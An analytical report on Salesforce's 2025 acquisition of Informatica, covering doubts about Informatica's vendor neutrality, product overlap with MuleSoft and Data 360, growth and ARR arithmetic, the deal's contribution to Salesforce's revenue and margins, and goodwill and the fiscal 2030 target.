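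In its results for the quarter to July 2026, Salesforce (2026) reported that Data 360 took in 104 trillion records and that Agentforce and Slack delivered 3.2 billion "Agentic Work Units". These figures measure use. They do not show how much of the work was correct, or whether agents that used Informatica's tools made fewer mistakes than agents without them.

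## Doubts about price, neutrality and product overlap, and the results since closing

When Salesforce announced the deal in May 2025, industry analysts saw its logic but doubted that Informatica would keep serving customers who preferred Salesforce's competitors. They also asked how Informatica's products would fit with those Salesforce already owned. Investors questioned whether Informatica was worth the price, given its slow overall growth. Salesforce has since published Informatica's revenue, so there is more evidence about its financial results than about its treatment of customers.

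### Whether Informatica could stay neutral

Informatica was known as the "Switzerland of data" because it worked with every large vendor's systems and favoured none. A bank could keep its data with Amazon, run its accounts on SAP and use Informatica to connect the two. If the bank later moved its data to Google, it could keep using Informatica.

The research firm BARC warned in *Salesforce To Acquire Informatica* that Informatica's neutrality might erode even if Salesforce did nothing to harm its rivals. Informatica depends on close cooperation with the big cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Salesforce's software increasingly competes with theirs, so they might cooperate less with a company that Salesforce owns. Customers who chose Informatica because they use several clouds would suffer most.

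BARC also worried about how Salesforce would focus Informatica's development. It compared the deal to buying a whole supermarket for the ingredients in one aisle. Salesforce mainly needs customer data, but Informatica also manages data on finance, operations and supply chains. If Salesforce developed Informatica mostly for its own products, a manufacturer that uses Informatica to track suppliers would keep its access but get fewer improvements.

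Price was another concern. Informatica had been pricing competitively to increase its annual recurring revenue, according to BARC, and customers who bought nothing else from Salesforce could not be sure this would last. BARC named Boomi, Precisely and Qlik as competitors ready to take nervous customers. In *Salesforce Signs Agreement to Acquire Data Management Vendor Informatica for $8 Billion*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, Kirkpatrick and Shimmin (2025) likewise thought that Salesforce's ownership could undermine Informatica's neutrality and give competitors an opening.

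Amit Walia, Informatica's chief executive, promised that it would remain the "Switzerland" of data management, and Salesforce kept the Informatica brand and partner network. Salesforce's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the SEC, lists Informatica as a separate offering that connects data "from any source", including older systems and other companies' clouds. The same paragraph describes it as a way to bring that data into Salesforce and Data 360. Informatica can do both, but a customer who wants to send data to a competitor's product would care which use gets more of the engineers' time.

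After the deal closed, Walia put more emphasis on Informatica being part of Salesforce. In *Why the timing was right for Salesforce's $8 billion acquisition of Informatica* (2025), an essay for Fortune, he wrote that Informatica was taking on "a fresh identity as part of a larger whole". He promised to keep helping organisations connect and manage their data, but did not mention neutrality.

In November 2026, a year after the closing, Informatica announced a wider integration with Microsoft, which is the best evidence that it still works with Salesforce's rivals. Microsoft sells its own CRM software, so this is the kind of connection that customers feared Salesforce would neglect. However, the announcement does not show whether Microsoft's customers will get the same prices, support and new features as Salesforce's.

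There is no sign of a mass departure of customers in Informatica's revenue, which was $456 million in the quarter to July 2026 and $470 million in the quarter to October. But departures would take time to reduce revenue. According to Salesforce's annual report, Informatica's customers had signed contracts for about $2.2 billion of future revenue at the end of January 2026. That equals more than 14 months of revenue at the July quarter's rate. A customer who decided to leave on the day the deal closed might still have been paying a year later. Renewal rates would show any departures sooner, but Salesforce's results for the July quarter do not include Informatica's renewal rates, customer numbers or cloud ARR.

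### Overlapping products and Salesforce's record with acquisitions

The antitrust authorities considered whether customers would still have enough suppliers. Existing Salesforce customers have the more practical problem of deciding which of the company's products to use. MuleSoft and Informatica can both move data between systems, and a customer that has spent years building connections in one would not want Salesforce to favour the other. BARC listed MuleSoft as a complication for this reason, and expected that combining the products would probably take years.

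Informatica also overlaps with Data 360. In its annual report, Salesforce writes that Data 360 "unifies, cleans, and harmonizes" data into one governed source, which could almost describe Informatica. The main difference is that Data 360 prepares data for use in Salesforce's own applications and agents, while Informatica can also organize data across systems unrelated to Salesforce.

In other areas the products complement each other. BARC noted that Informatica had little experience with unstructured data, such as emails and documents. Data 360 already handled such data and processed 22 terabytes of it in the quarter to July 2026. BARC also thought customers of both companies might save money by buying a bundle, although this would make it harder to leave.

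Analysts disagreed about what Salesforce's earlier purchases suggested. Salesforce bought MuleSoft for $6.5 billion in 2018, Tableau for $15.7 billion in 2019 and Slack for $27.7 billion in 2021. According to BARC, Tableau lost many executives after Salesforce integrated it, and customers who used it on its own had trouble with prices and saw the product get less attention. BARC also thought that Salesforce had struggled to integrate Slack and MuleSoft deeply. Kirkpatrick and Shimmin were more positive, saying Salesforce "did well" with similar challenges at Tableau, but they expected Informatica to be much more complicated. Neither analysis gave figures for customer losses or price increases, so both are informed opinions. Futurum disclosed that it does or has done business with companies named in its article.

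Slack's recent results suggest that Salesforce's acquisitions can take a long time to pay off. In the quarter to July 2026, five years after the purchase, Slack's new annual contract value grew at its fastest rate since Salesforce bought it. Salesforce gave no dollar figure, but the growth is evidence against the view that Slack declined under its ownership. If Informatica takes as long, it will be hard to judge the acquisition from its first-year results.

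Salesforce's revenue reporting makes the overlap hard to study from outside. Since early 2026 it has put Informatica, MuleSoft, Tableau, Data 360 and its general platform into one category. Subscription revenue in this category grew 20% in the year to the July quarter, from $3.01 billion to $3.62 billion. Informatica contributed $440 million of the new total. Without it, the category grew by only 5.7%, compared with 7.6% for the category covering sales, service and other applications. Any increase in demand for Salesforce's other data products from owning Informatica was too small to stand out in these figures. The category is so broad that fast growth at Data 360 could be offsetting a decline elsewhere, or a customer could have replaced MuleSoft with Informatica without changing the total.

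BARC feared that Informatica would lose leaders as Tableau had. Walia was still running Informatica in December 2025, but none of the seven executive officers that Salesforce listed in February 2026 came from there. Salesforce as a whole was cutting costs, and its restructuring charges, which include severance pay, rose to $174 million in the six months to July 2026 from $40 million a year earlier. Salesforce did not attribute any of these charges to Informatica, so they are not evidence of job cuts there.

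### How fast Informatica was growing before the sale

Those who thought Informatica was a bargain could cite its cloud ARR, which grew 28% in the year to June 2025. Sceptics could cite its total ARR, which grew only 3.1% over the same period because Informatica lost ARR on its older software as customers moved to the cloud.

Suppose a customer pays $100,000 a year for Informatica software on its own servers and then moves to the cloud version for $150,000. Informatica's cloud ARR rises by $150,000, but its other ARR falls by $100,000, so total ARR rises by only $50,000. Because of the same effect across the whole company, total ARR rose by only around $52 million while cloud ARR rose by about $198 million.

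Either side can use this arithmetic. Total growth should speed up as customers finish moving to the cloud and the shrinking part of the business weighs on it less. But the cloud business will also run out of existing customers to convert. About $820 million of ARR was still outside the cloud in June 2025, enough for several years of conversions at that pace, after which Informatica would need new customers or larger contracts.

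After deducting the cash it acquired, Salesforce paid about 4.8 times Informatica's total ARR, which would be cheap if the business were growing at 28% but expensive if it were growing at 3%.

BARC saw a further risk in the price because the big cloud providers were building basic data management into their own services, and the data platforms Snowflake and Databricks were encouraging customers to combine specialist tools instead of buying a full suite like Informatica's. Salesforce bought Informatica because AI agents need good data, but agents might also automate much of the work of designing and maintaining data connections. BARC expected this automation to disrupt traditional tools within a decade, which could make some of Informatica's software less valuable.

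### How much of Salesforce's growth came from the purchase

Informatica added $399 million to Salesforce's revenue between the closing on 18 November 2025 and the end of January 2026, including $388 million from subscriptions and support. The table shows Informatica's effect on growth in the two most recent quarters, in rounded percentages.

| | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
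| Salesforce's revenue | $11.35 billion | $11.63 billion |
| Revenue a year earlier | $10.24 billion | $10.26 billion |
| Growth | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Informatica's revenue | $456 million | $470 million |
| Informatica's share of the growth | 4.5 points | 4.6 points |
| Growth without Informatica | 6.4% | 8.8% |

The October figures come from Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) and Wheatley's *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026). The revenue for a year earlier comes from Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025).

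In the July quarter, Informatica accounted for about 41% of Salesforce's additional revenue. Salesforce would have gained this revenue even if the deal had produced no extra sales, because it began including Informatica's revenue in its accounts after the closing. To show that the companies grow faster together, Salesforce would need evidence that Informatica is selling more than it would have sold alone, or that owning it helps to sell other Salesforce products.

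Informatica's revenue of $456 million in May to July 2026 was 12% higher than the $407 million it earned in April to June 2025. That looks like a clear improvement, since revenue had grown by less than 2% in the year before. But the comparison is rough because the periods differ by a month, and companies record much of the revenue from some software licences when a contract starts, so a few large renewals can raise a quarter's revenue.

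ARR avoids some of that distortion. Informatica's $440 million of subscription and support revenue in the July quarter comes to $1.76 billion a year, only about 2% more than its ARR of $1.72 billion in June 2025. Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026) reported $454 million for the October quarter, which on a yearly basis is about 6% above the June 2025 ARR. This comparison is also imperfect, because ARR and revenue are different measures. The figures suggest that Informatica has kept growing under Salesforce, but they don't clearly show that its growth has sped up.

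Salesforce's business outside Informatica grew faster in the October quarter, partly because of newer acquisitions. Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of the customer service company Fin during the quarter. In August it had expected Fin and another acquisition, Contentful, to add $200 million to revenue by the end of January 2027. Even if all $200 million had arrived by October, growth without Informatica, Fin and Contentful would have been about 6.8%, slightly more than in the July quarter.

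Informatica's boost to annual growth has largely ended. Salesforce already owned Informatica for eleven weeks of the quarter to January 2026, so if Informatica brings in $470 million again in the quarter to January 2027, its contribution will be only $71 million higher than a year earlier, adding about 0.6 points to growth. This explains much of the drop from 13% growth in the quarter to October to the 8% to 10% that Salesforce forecast for the next quarter. Investors knew when the deal had closed, however, so it does not explain why the forecast disappointed them. Salesforce forecast revenue of at most $12.29 billion, below the $12.34 billion analysts had expected, and its shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading, according to Wheatley.

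### Whether the deal has raised Salesforce's profits

In May 2025 Salesforce expected the purchase of Informatica to start improving its operating margin in the second year after closing. It later forecast that this would happen within 12 months of closing, by 18 November 2026.

Salesforce's overall margin is a poor test of this forecast. Informatica provides only about 4% of revenue, so even if its margin were ten points higher than the rest of the company's, the combined margin would rise by 0.4 points, which other changes can easily outweigh. Salesforce's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock awards, restructuring and the gradual write-down of acquired assets, was 34.1% in the July quarter, down from 34.3% a year earlier. It then reached 36.4% in the October quarter, according to Eastmoney. The standard margin, which includes those costs, was 22.8% in the October quarter, up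 from 21.3% a year earlier.

Earnings per share are even harder to interpret. In the October quarter, adjusted earnings per share rose 27%, but net income fell 2.5%, according to Xinhua. Much of the gap comes from a $25 billion share repurchase that Salesforce began in March 2026. With fewer shares, each gets a larger part of the profit, however Informatica performs. Salesforce also borrowed nearly $25 billion in the first half of the fiscal year, which helps explain why its interest expense rose from $67 million in the July quarter a year earlier to $473 million in the latest one.

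Informatica had to earn roughly $350 million a year before tax, or 19% of its revenue, to cover the cost of financing the deal and raise Salesforce's earnings per share. Interest on the $6 billion in loans was about $265 million a year. Salesforce also used about $2.1 billion of its own cash, net of the cash it acquired, which would have earned some $85 million a year at 4%.

Informatica probably passed that test on the adjusted measure. Its operating profit in its last independent quarter was $60.9 million, or about $244 million a year, after deducting stock awards and the write-down of older acquisitions, so the adjusted figure would be higher. Raising Salesforce's operating margin was much harder, because Informatica's adjusted margin had to be above Salesforce's 34%. Salesforce did not report Informatica's profit separately in its July results, so the forecast remains unconfirmed.

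### Goodwill, intangible assets and the target for 2030

Salesforce recorded a total price of $9.64 billion for Informatica. Accounting rules require it to divide that price among the things it bought. Salesforce lists acquired technology and customer relationships as intangible assets and spreads their cost over several years, which reduces its standard profit but not its adjusted profit. Goodwill is the amount by which the price exceeds the value of the acquired assets minus debts. Salesforce does not write goodwill down on a schedule, but must write it down if the acquired business turns out to be worth less than expected.

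At the end of January 2026, Salesforce had $57.9 billion of goodwill and $6.8 billion of intangible assets from all its acquisitions, together more than half of its total assets. Amortization of acquired intangible assets has risen since it bought Informatica, reaching $522 million in the July 2026 quarter, $142 million more than a year earlier. Informatica is the largest recent purchase and presumably accounts for most of the increase. Partly because of this increase, Salesforce's GAAP operating profit was $2.33 billion, the same as a year earlier, even though revenue had risen by $1.1 billion.

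Salesforce's revenue under contract but not yet earned grew 14% in the year to January 2026, to $72.4 billion. Without the $2.2 billion from Informatica, it would have grown about 11%.

In his letter in the annual report, Benioff wrote that Salesforce had raised its revenue target for fiscal 2030 to $63 billion after a "strong start with Informatica". Salesforce had then owned Informatica for only a few months, too short a time to see many customers renew. It now expects revenue of about $46.3 billion for the year to January 2027, so it must grow by nearly 11% a year for three more years to reach the target. In October and November 2026, Salesforce agreed to buy Braze for about $5.6 billion and Cresta for $2.7 billion, and their revenue would also count towards the $63 billion unless Salesforce excludes it.
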